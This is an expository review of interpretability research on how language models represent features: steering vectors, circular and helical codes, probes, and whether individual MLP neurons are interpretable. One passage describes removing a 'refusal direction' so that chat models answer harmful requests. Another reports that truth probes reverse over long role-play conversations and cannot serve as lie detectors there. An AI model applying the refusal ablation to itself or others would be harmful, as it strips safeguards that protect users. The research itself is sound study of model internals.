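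### Changing directions to change outputs

Othello allows a stricter test, because changing one stone determines exactly which moves become legal or illegal. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for one square to the residual stream at every layer, and compared OthelloGPT's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 test positions, flipping a stone's colour cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a stone cut it from 2.73 to 0.02. The earlier method, which repeatedly adjusted activations using a nonlinear probe, left averages of 0.12 and 0.11 errors respectively. This is strong evidence that the model uses these directions. It also has other ways of finding legal moves, since from about the middle of the game the correct moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board does.

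Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in layer 19 of Llama 2 7B whose activation tracks release dates. Fixing that activation at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, film and book.

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) reports a larger experiment on the same model and data. For 1,400 titles, Modell steered the last token of the title towards each year from 1950 to 2020, using a separate vector for each year, and measured how likely the model was to answer with a year within two years of the target. Steering worked best at layers 8 and 14, dropped sharply after layer 15 and had no effect from layer 20 onwards. Linear probes could read the dates just as well in those later layers, so a feature can be readable at a layer where changing it has no effect. Attention had probably already copied the date to later tokens, so changing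 it at the title came too late to affect the answer.

Lee and colleagues survey studies that steer models on many less clearly defined traits, including sentiment, toxicity, political perspective, sycophancy and refusal. Arditi and colleagues' 2024 work on refusal is probably the best known. Removing a single direction from the residual stream made chat models answer harmful requests that they would normally refuse, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

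Removing a direction is a simple form of concept erasure. Belrose and colleagues published a more careful method, LEACE, in 2023. It makes the average activation the same for texts with and without the concept, while changing the activations as little as possible. No linear classifier can then predict the concept better than a constant guess. If the model loses an ability after the erasure, it was probably using something that the erasure removed. But the concept may survive in a nonlinear form. In OthelloGPT, for example, nonlinear probes recovered the whole board almost perfectly, even though linear probes could hardly distinguish black from white.

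### How reliable is steering?

Researchers usually compute a steering vector for a chat model from pairs of prompts, one ending in an answer that shows a behaviour and the other in an answer that does not. The vector is the average difference between their activations. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested this method on layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 multiple-choice datasets about behaviours and personality traits. Braun computed each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions.

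Steering works on average but often fails on individual questions. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering shifted 29% to 43% of answers in the wrong direction, depending on the kind of prompt used to build the vector. For the six least steerable datasets, around half of the answers shifted in the wrong direction. The paper also cites earlier findings that strong steering makes the text worse and that vectors often stop working when the prompt format changes.

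For most datasets, a vector built from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500, so too little data is not the main problem. Braun found two geometric properties that predict which datasets will produce vectors that steer well.

- **Agreement between pairs.** If two pairs have the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), their average is (1, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with it. Differences of (1, 2) and (1, −2) also average to (1, 0), but the similarity is only 0.45. The steering vector is the same, yet in the second case it describes neither example well.
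- **Separation along the vector.** Braun projects the activations for both kinds of answer onto the steering direction and divides the distance between the two averages by the typical spread. Averages 4 apart with a spread of 1 give a score of 4 and almost no overlap. With a spread of 4 the score is 1, and the two groups overlap heavily.

Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. That is plausible, but a correlation across datasets doesn't establish it. Some datasets may put several behaviours under one label, and each behaviour could have its own direction. Braun also built steering vectors from seven kinds of prompt and found that they pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each behaviour has one true direction that any good method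 would find.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) correlates measures of separation with steerability for every combination of dataset and layer. It defines steerability as the slope of the model's average preference for the target answer as steering strength increases. This average can rise even when a large minority of answers move the wrong way, so a high slope doesn't guarantee that a vector will work on a particular input.

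### Why would features be linear?

The most developed explanation starts from how language models turn their final vector into probabilities. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, study a simplified world in which yes-or-no concepts, such as "female" and "royal", determine each next token. A context fixes the values of some of these concepts but not others.

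With λ for the final vector and γ for unembedding vectors, as before, the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are λ(x)·(γ("queen") − γ("king")). Suppose that gender is independent of the other concepts. A context that leaves gender open, such as "I am a", should then favour the feminine word to the same degree in every pair:

λ(x)·(γ("queen") − γ("king")) = λ(x)·(γ("woman") − γ("man"))

If this holds for enough contexts to span the space, the two differences must be equal, because only identical vectors have the same dot product with every vector in a spanning set. Mikolov and colleagues noticed this regularity in 2013. In general, though, the contexts that leave gender open span only part of the space, so we can conclude only that the two differences have the same projection onto that part.

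The second half of the argument covers contexts that settle gender, such as "She was crowned", after which the probability of "king" should be close to zero. Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, never gives exactly zero, so making the log-odds larger always slightly reduces the cross-entropy loss (the standard loss, which penalises low probability on the correct token). Jiang and colleagues prove that in a simplified version of this problem, gradient descent stretches the differences for all the word pairs along the same direction. Suppose the differences for two pairs start at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and training adds 10 to the first coordinate of each. They become (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine similarity rises from −1 to 0.98.

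In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between differences for the same concept was at least 0.97. The alignment was weaker in Llama 2 7B, but the average difference between French and Spanish versions of a text was still more similar to the matching word-pair directions than to unrelated ones. The proofs give each context and token its own freely adjustable vector and do not model layers, so they cannot explain what happens inside a deep network.

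A different explanation is that linear features take little computation to retrieve, which is in line with Elhage and colleagues' argument about dot products. Nanda and colleagues suggest something similar, since one matrix multiplication can give each neuron a different selection of linear features. This explanation would apply at any layer followed by further computation, but Lee and colleagues consider it largely speculative.

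The training text may also affect whether a model represents truth as a direction. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones, so knowing whether the text so far is true helps predict what comes next. The network first memorised individual facts, and much later began to separate true from false statements along a linear direction. This shows one way a truth direction can arise, and Ravfogel and colleagues found a matching pattern in pretrained language models.

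### Theory for the last layer, evidence from the middle

The arguments of Jiang and colleagues and of Park, Choe and Veitch concern the vector just before the output probabilities, but in experiments the clearest linear features appear in earlier layers. In the studies that Lee and colleagues review, probing and steering for sentiment and toxicity work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end. Much the same is true for political perspective. For a group of traits that includes refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness, the best layer was the 15th of 28. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes stopped improving about halfway through the model. Most of the nonlinear representations in the survey came from the last layer.

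These results are consistent with the theory because the two concern different features. The theory covers concepts that distinguish one possible next token from another, such as "king" from "queen". Most of the experiments test properties of the text so far, such as its truth or sentiment, which the final vector needs to keep only as far as they affect the next token. Claims about middle layers therefore have to rest on the experiments alone.

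The probing and steering experiments above also don't test key vectors directly, because they used the residual stream. Value vectors are in the same space as the residual stream, so the evidence applies more readily to them. A key vector comes after the MLP's nonlinearity, which need not preserve directions. In the toy MLP from the first section, adding (0, 2) to h = (2, 1) changes the key from (2, 1, 0) to (2, 3, 1). Adding the same (0, 2) to h = (2, −3) leaves the key at (2, 0, 0), because the second and third neurons stay off. A feature can therefore have a fixed direction in the residual stream without having one in the key.

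## Which features are not single, fixed directions?

Most of the results so far fit the idea that each feature has one fixed direction, but some features of language models don't. Days of the week take up a plane, a count of characters takes up about six dimensions, and a direction that separates true answers from false ones at the start of a conversation can rank them in the wrong order by the end.

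### Days on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week, and the months of the year, in order around circles. A single direction running from Monday to Sunday would put those two days farthest apart, even though Monday follows Sunday.

Two unrelated one-dimensional features also span a plane, so finding a plane doesn't show that a feature is two-dimensional. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude are their example of independent parts. Directions for different dog breeds would be parts that are never active together.

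A circle cannot be split in either way. On a circle of radius 1, if a point's first coordinate is 1, its second must be 0, so the coordinates are not independent, and rotating the axes doesn't make them so. Most points also have two nonzero coordinates. Real activations satisfy the definition only approximately, so Engels and colleagues scored how closely each candidate met it. To find candidates, they clustered similar directions from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Of 1,000 clusters in GPT-2, those for days, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

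A circle makes it easy to add days. Put Monday at 0° and each later day a seventh of a turn, 51.4°, further round. Friday is then at 205.7°. Adding four days turns it by another 205.7°, to 411.4°, which is the same angle as 51.4°, or Tuesday. In coordinates, Friday is (−0.901, −0.434), and the rotation gives

first coordinate: (−0.901)(−0.901) − (−0.434)(−0.434) = 0.623

second coordinate: (−0.434)(−0.901) + (−0.901)(−0.434) = 0.782

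which is Tuesday's position. On a line, 4 + 4 = 8 would overshoot Sunday, and the model would need another step to subtract 7.

To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 day questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, although it has the circles too. In the two larger models, the researchers moved the day's point on the circle to another day's position and set the rest of the vector to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole vector from a prompt about the other day. In Mistral, they also moved the point inside and outside the circle, and the model's answer changed with the point's angle.

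So these models get the day from the circle, but the interventions don't show whether they then rotate it. The circle also seems to be continuous, since Mistral's representation of "very late on Monday" lies towards Tuesday.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied problems of the form a + b, with numbers from 0 to 99, in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the residual stream at each number with a line plus four circles:

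helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The matrix C maps these nine values into the residual stream. A number's position on the circle with period 10 gives its last digit, and its position on the circle with period 2 shows whether it is odd or even. For example, 27 and 37 have the same position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, but different positions on the line and on the circle with period 100.

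To test the fit, the researchers ran GPT-J on one problem, replaced the vector for its first number with the helix's prediction for a different number, and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. It rose by 7.21 at the best layer, compared with 8.34 when they used the new number's actual vector. Keeping only the nine directions along which the vectors vary most gave 6.13, and a polynomial with as many terms gave 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order didn't have this effect, so overfitting is an unlikely explanation.

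In 27 + 35, the last digits 7 and 5 are at 252° and 180° on the circle with period 10. These angles add up to 432°, which is equivalent to 72°, the position of 2, the last digit of 62. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two helices to the last token, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use identities like the one in the Friday example, but could not isolate that computation. The helix also doesn't fully account for numbers, since it did worse than the nine directions of greatest variation on integer division, on multiplying by 1.5 and on solving x − a = 0.

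### Curves that look straight to a linear probe

In text with a fixed line width, a model has to track how many characters the current line already has. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages formed a twisting curve that needed six dimensions to capture 95% of its variance. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), so a high R² is not enough to show that a feature is a single direction.

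Both can be true. For example, if a model represents t as (cos t, sin t, t), which traces a helix, a probe that reads the third coordinate recovers t perfectly but misses the other two. The probes for dates in the previous section may have missed a curve in the same way, since Gurnee and colleagues note that earlier work found such a curve for the years of the 20th century.

The model uses the whole curve. Moving the activation from one count's average to another's within the six-dimensional subspace changed whether Claude broke the line. Deleting that subspace did much more damage when the next token was a line break than when it was not. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* followed a small transformer as it learned a similar task. Deleting the subspace had no effect early in training, but did more damage as the curve formed.

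Gurnee and colleagues argue that a line would work badly, partly because fitting 150 distinguishable positions on it requires either very long vectors or very small gaps between positions. A curve can keep the positions apart using vectors of similar length.

Curves also help the model compare quantities. An attention head has to detect when the character count is close to the line width, and it compares vectors with a dot product. If each quantity were one number, the dot product would multiply them. A nearly full line with 42 of 45 characters would score 1,890, less than the 2,000 for a line with 20 of 100. With curves, the head can rotate one so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, and the dot product then peaks just before the line is full.

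Curvature also affects steering. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of integers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one matched the distribution's mean and spread. With the spread fixed at 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 formed a curve. Adding a multiple of the difference between the average activations for means of 700 and 300 moved the predicted mean from 300 to 500, as intended, but also increased the spread well beyond 100. Moving the activations along the curve instead kept the spread close to 100.

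A straight path between two points on a curve leaves the curve. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on a circle of radius 1, but the midpoint between them, (0.5, 0.5), is only 0.71 from the centre. Moving along the straight path therefore also changes anything the model computes from that distance. This may explain some side effects of steering vectors in general, but Sarfati and colleagues tested only numerical sequences.

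### Position stored as magnitude

All of these codes use several directions at a time. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found one that also uses vector length. They trained gated recurrent networks, which keep everything they have read in a single vector, to repeat up to nine random tokens. The smallest networks gave each token the same direction wherever it appeared and stored its position as the length of the vector they added.

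Suppose token A is (1, 0) and B is (0, 1), and the first, second and third positions have scales 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence B, A, B is then

1·(0, 1) + 0.1·(1, 0) + 0.01·(0, 1) = (0.1, 1.01)

The largest component is B, so the network outputs B and subtracts (0, 1). That leaves (0.1, 0.01), whose largest component is A. Subtracting (0.1, 0) leaves (0, 0.01), which is B again. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off the outer layers to reach the inner ones. No subspace is reserved for the second token, because all positions share the same directions.

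Three descriptions of the code were tested by using each to change tokens in the stored sequence and counting how often the network then output the intended sequence.

| Hidden units | One subspace per position | One subspace per pair of neighbouring tokens | One magnitude per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
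| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Networks with more capacity use linear subspaces. The magnitude-based edits also work on them, probably because their gates for taking in tokens also close in order, which the edits can imitate. Language models are far larger, but they also have far more to store. Csordás and colleagues think similar codes could arise in transformers, but they did not test this.

### Directions that change over a conversation

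A feature can have a single direction in one context but not keep it in the next. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They recorded the residual stream at the answer token for both "Yes" and "No", and trained a linear probe to tell factual answers from nonfactual ones. They then measured the margin, which is the probe's score for the factual answer minus its score for the other, summed over questions. A negative margin means the probe tends to score the wrong answers higher.

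A short "opposite day" prompt with two examples of reversed answers was enough to make the margin negative. The probe might only have learned which answer the model was expected to give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data, so the probe had to find a direction that worked both with and without the reversal.

Even this direction did not work consistently when the researchers replayed two prewritten conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which it preaches about chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin stayed positive for general science questions but became negative for questions on the topic of each conversation. The model's own answers changed in the same way. Its accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

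In a script where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science fiction stories had much less effect, even one about a language model becoming conscious. The margin also reversed in the 12B version of Gemma 3, but it changed little in the 4B version.

The effect of steering can also reverse with context. A direction taken from the token before the answer pushed the model towards "yes" on the chakra questions in an empty context, but towards "no" after the chakra conversation. On the consciousness questions, it worked the same way in both contexts.

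These results have two possible explanations. Factuality may really change direction, or the direction may have represented something else all along, such as what the character the model is playing would hold to be true. Lampinen and colleagues favour an explanation based on role play. OthelloGPT illustrates how the second explanation could work. A probe for "black" trained only on black's turns would give reversed answers on white's turns, although the model's "mine" direction never changes. The few conversations studied don't show which explanation is right for factuality. In either case, a probe tested only on short prompts can't be trusted as a lie detector in a long conversation.

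### From directions to subspaces

Chris Olah, who helped to formulate the hypothesis in 2022, replied to an earlier version of Engels and colleagues' paper in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He argued that the original definition combined the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly, meaning that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature's vector changes only its intensity. Olah considers linearity much more fundamental. If it failed, researchers would have to reconsider questions as basic as how to think about a network's weights, whereas most interpretability methods would need little change to handle multi-dimensional features.

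Circles pass Olah's test. The plane of the days can be added to whatever else the vector contains, and each day still has its own direction within the plane, so a probe for "Tuesday" works. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense. They propose replacing the sum of directions with a sum of small subspaces:

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + … + Vₘfₘ

Each fᵢ is now a short list of numbers instead of a single strength. The columns of Vᵢ span that feature's subspace, which should be nearly orthogonal to the other features' subspaces.

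Treating the days as seven one-dimensional features would preserve the original hypothesis but leave out the order that makes addition work. Neighbouring days on an even circle also have a dot product of 0.62, far from the near-orthogonality that superposition requires. Gurnee and colleagues describe character counts both as a curve and as a set of features. Ten sparse features, each active over a range of counts, closely reproduce the curve, with two or three active at a time.

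The broader hypothesis is easier to satisfy and could become trivial, because any set of activations lies in some subspace. It is informative only if the subspace is small and its contents combine with other features by addition. The second condition can fail, as when Sarfati and colleagues could not reconstruct the activations for all combinations of mean and spread by adding the curve for the mean to the curve for the spread.

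Onion codes are a different kind of exception. In the toy version, the vector is still a sum, with one fixed vector for "A in second place" and another for "A in third place", but these two are parallel and differ only in length. No linear probe can reliably tell them apart, and scaling a token's vector changes the token's position instead of its intensity.

| Result | Every feature has one direction | Every feature has a small subspace, and features add |
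|---|---|---|
| Days, months, numbers, character counts | Refuted | Survives |
| Mean and spread of a number sequence | Refuted | Survives only if the two count as one feature |
| Onion codes | Refuted | Refuted in small recurrent networks, untested in transformers |
| Factuality in conversations | Refuted if the feature is truth, but perhaps not if it is truth according to a role | Same |

Nothing in the table contradicts the weak form of the hypothesis, that some features have directions. But the weak form doesn't imply that any particular feature has one, and facts like "Chrome was developed by Google" may be less likely to. Lee and colleagues list a 2025 study of GPT-J and OLMo 7B that found linear representations for relations whose two sides often appear together in text, such as country and capital, but none for rarer pairings such as company and CEO.

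## Do individual MLP neurons read and write recognisable concepts?

A key vector has one entry per neuron, so the most direct way to split it is neuron by neuron. The pieces would be meaningful if individual neurons fired on recognisable kinds of text and added recognisable content to the residual stream. Interpretability researchers had largely abandoned this idea by 2023, but several groups returned to it in 2025 and 2026, and they disagree about how far it holds.

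### What fires a neuron, and what does it add?

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia articles. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer, 160 in all, and measured each neuron's activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training set. The sentence "I love dogs", for instance, has the prefixes "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". Graduate students in natural language processing then read the 25 prefixes that activated each neuron most strongly and noted any pattern that at least three of them shared.

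The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted a pattern. In layers 1 to 9 most patterns were shallow, often a shared last word. For example, one neuron in the first layer fired on prefixes ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards more of the patterns concerned meaning, as with a neuron in layer 16 that fired on prefixes about television shows. Deleting the last word of a prefix reduced the activation less in the upper layers than in the lower ones, which fits the students' labels.

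Three prefixes out of 25 is a low threshold, and Geva and colleagues did not repeat the exercise with random directions, which might also have produced some patterns. It is also unclear what should count as one pattern. Of the 25 top prefixes for one neuron in layer 5, 21 end in the word "press". Some of these are about pressing a button, others about journalists, and one about a wrestling move. The neuron therefore has one main pattern if prefixes are grouped by word, but at least three if they are grouped by meaning.

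To find out what a neuron adds, Geva and colleagues treated its output vector as the model's final vector, taking its dot product with every token's unembedding vector and ranking the tokens by score. If the output vector is (1, 0) and the unembedding vectors are (3, 0) for "part" and (0, 3) for "jail", the scores are 3 and 0, so the neuron promotes "part".

They then compared each neuron's top-ranked token with the token that followed its strongest trigger. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never matched. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for random guesses. A few neurons matched far more often. One in layer 15 promotes "part", which was the next word after 92% of its top 50 triggers, including one ending in "owing in large".

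A neuron can add something recognisable without predicting the exact next word, so 3.5% probably understates the share of readable output vectors. In a 2022 follow-up, Geva and colleagues looked at the highest-ranked tokens of each output vector as a group and argued that many of these groups express a concept.

Even when individual neurons' output vectors are readable, the layer's combined output often can't be read from any one of them. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any single neuron.

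### Why researchers turned away from neurons

Many neurons fire on texts that seem unrelated, and researchers call them polysemantic. Anthropic (2023) described one in a small language model that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the best-known example, a neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Superposition is one explanation for the polysemanticity observed in neurons. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must help represent several features. But a rotation can also produce polysemantic neurons without superposition, as the toy example in the first section showed.

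Systematic attempts to describe neurons also went badly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. In Anthropic's study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. At OpenAI, Cammarata had started a project that used a language model to write the descriptions. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable.

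*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists further reasons why much of the field moved from individual neurons to sparse autoencoders, whose learned directions can each combine many neurons. Descriptions of the same neuron changed with the dataset used to produce them. Representations seemed to change from layer to layer, which made it hard to relate neurons in different layers. Some computations, such as recalling a fact, seemed to be spread over many neurons.

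### Neurons against sparse autoencoders

Few studies checked whether autoencoder features were easier to interpret than the neurons they replaced. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, using SAEBench, a set of automatic tests designed for autoencoder features. They treated each neuron as a feature and ran the tests on five models. The table gives some of the results for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B.

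| Test | Sparse autoencoder | All neurons | Ten strongest neurons per token | Neurons of a random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting activations from a written description | 0.782 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Classifying text from a few features | 0.846 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Splitting one simple concept over several features (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Separating correlated properties, such as gender and profession | 0.170 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |

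Neurons performed almost as well as the autoencoder on classification and were less likely to split a simple concept across several features. The autoencoder was better at separating correlated properties, although Ye and colleagues found the scores on that test highly unstable. The results were similar in Llama 3.1 8B.

The trained neurons' score of 0.710 on descriptions looks less impressive beside the 0.679 scored by neurons in the random network, which have learned nothing. Counting only the ten strongest neurons at each token raised the trained score to 0.772, almost level with the autoencoder's, which suggests that strong activations are easier to describe than weak ones. But those ten neurons account for only 16% of the variance in the MLP's output.

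One of the researchers also labelled features by hand, without knowing their source, using the ten texts that activated each feature most. Of 50 neurons, 8 expressed a concept, 6 responded to a surface pattern such as a particular word, and 36 had no clear pattern. For 50 autoencoder features, the counts were 9, 6 and 35. With one annotator and such small samples, the difference between 8 and 9 is not meaningful. Neurons were therefore "nearly as interpretable" as autoencoder features here, but about 70% of both were uninterpretable. Geva and colleagues' students found a pattern in every neuron, but they counted any pattern that appeared in at least three texts.

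Two sets of features for the same MLP can score similarly and both look meaningful while having little in common. Ye and colleagues compared the neurons' output vectors with the directions of a transcoder, a second network trained to imitate an MLP while keeping few of its own units active. The closest transcoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.3 for 41% of neurons and above 0.9 for only 5.7%. Yet 14 of 43 transcoder features with no matching neuron expressed a concept. Ye and colleagues could not tell whether the transcoder had broken neurons down into simpler features or introduced features that the MLP doesn't have.

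### Neurons in circuits

Labelling texts shows when a neuron is active, but only an intervention can show whether the model relies on that neuron. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, small sets of neurons that account for a particular behaviour.

Arora and colleagues first tested subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", Llama 3.1 8B should give "does" a higher probability than "do". They estimated how much each neuron contributes to this preference, kept the neurons with the largest contributions, and fixed all the others at their average activation. Keeping about 200 neurons, out of some 459,000 at every token, preserved almost all of the preference. When they fixed only those 200, the preference almost disappeared. Circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller than these circuits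 of neurons.

Neurons looked much worse in earlier circuit studies because those studies used the entries of the MLP's output, the value vector, as their units. Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from these entries were about 100 times larger than circuits built from entries of the key vector. They suggest this is because the nonlinearity singles out the axes of the key vector but not those of the residual stream. The value vector's entries are therefore not natural units, though the vector can still be split into the contributions of individual neurons.

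The second task used 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, 257 neurons contributed substantially, and the researchers picked out 23 with particularly meaningful automatic descriptions. They sorted these into six groups named "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. Steering any of the other groups except "state" also changed the answer.

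One "say a capital" neuron, in layer 23, mattered across the whole set of questions. According to its automatically generated description, it fires on the word "is" in text about state capitals. Rescaling its activation alone switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state (from "Austin" to "Texas", for example) for most questions.

This is good evidence that some neurons have recognisable functions that the model depends on. It is weaker evidence about neurons in general, because Arora and colleagues chose the 23 for their clear descriptions and left out the other 234 in the circuit. They also say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

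### Are neurons "already clean"?

In October 2026 Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, claimed that in preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Cammarata counts the two signs separately because a gated neuron can either add or subtract its output vector.

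On this view, most of the apparent polysemanticity that remains comes from how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated triggers. Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalization and presents the wider account as a working hypothesis.

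Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on judgement calls. For example, one neuron fires strongly on the Titanic and weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines. Whether it counts as having one job depends on how much weight weak activations get and how broad a job can be. The increase from 1.7% in 2023 to 90% in 2026 is therefore partly due to a change of standard, along with better tools and newer models.

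*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, gives more precise measurements for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Keeping the strongest 7.8% of activations in the selected experts and setting the rest to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%. That increase is small but not negligible, since Shazeer's switch from ReLU to SwiGLU, which most of the industry has adopted, lowered loss by 2.4%.

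Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later neurons use its output. They grouped each neuron's activations into "modes" with similar connections. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

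AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. A model given only the description could tell passages that fire the neuron from random passages with 95% accuracy, but this is a fairly easy test because random passages rarely match the description. Predicting the activation at every token is harder. When the researchers replaced strong activations with predictions based on the description, they undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. The agents could also write texts that fired neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is hard to do with a wrong description.

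All of these sparsity figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, measuring the smallest share of neurons that keeps the rise in loss within 2.9%. In all four model families that don't use mixture-of-experts, this share fell as the models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it needs about twenty times as many per token.

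| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The number of neurons needed matters more than the percentage for anyone who wants to read a key vector neuron by neuron. If Llama 3 8B needed 20% of its neurons, each key vector would still have nearly 2,900 relevant entries. Arora and colleagues' circuits are much smaller because they explain only the choice between two verb forms, and because the remaining neurons stay at their average activation instead of being set to zero.

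Experts can also make neurons look more selective than they are. A router may send similar tokens to the same expert, so a neuron there receives only tokens that the router has already sorted. In two models with experts, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective within those groups. This may not apply to the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. Their 7.8% figure excludes a shared expert that runs on every token. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, although ranking all neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%.

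None of this refutes the claim that 90% of poles have one main job. A model could need 286,000 neurons per token even if each had a single job, which inneratom-ai plans to test in a separate labelling study. A sparse model could also have meaningless neurons. Sparsity affects how much there is to read in a key vector, but labels are needed to tell whether it is readable.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different concern, about the text on which researchers test neurons. A central purpose of interpretability is to explain unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and a description that works on ordinary text may not work there. The earlier finding that descriptions change with the dataset gives this objection some force.

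### Two triggers, one output

Much of the disagreement arises because some researchers judge a neuron by what activates it and others by what it outputs. Shone and Dunlap give the example of neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by its triggers but not if judged by its output, because it adds the token "John" both times.

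An automatic description of when this neuron fires doesn't mention "John". A careless reading of its output vector would miss it too, because the neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds the output vector with its sign reversed. Cammarata reports a similar problem with the Titanic neuron. Many of its apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", but the tool that judged them used only the preceding text.

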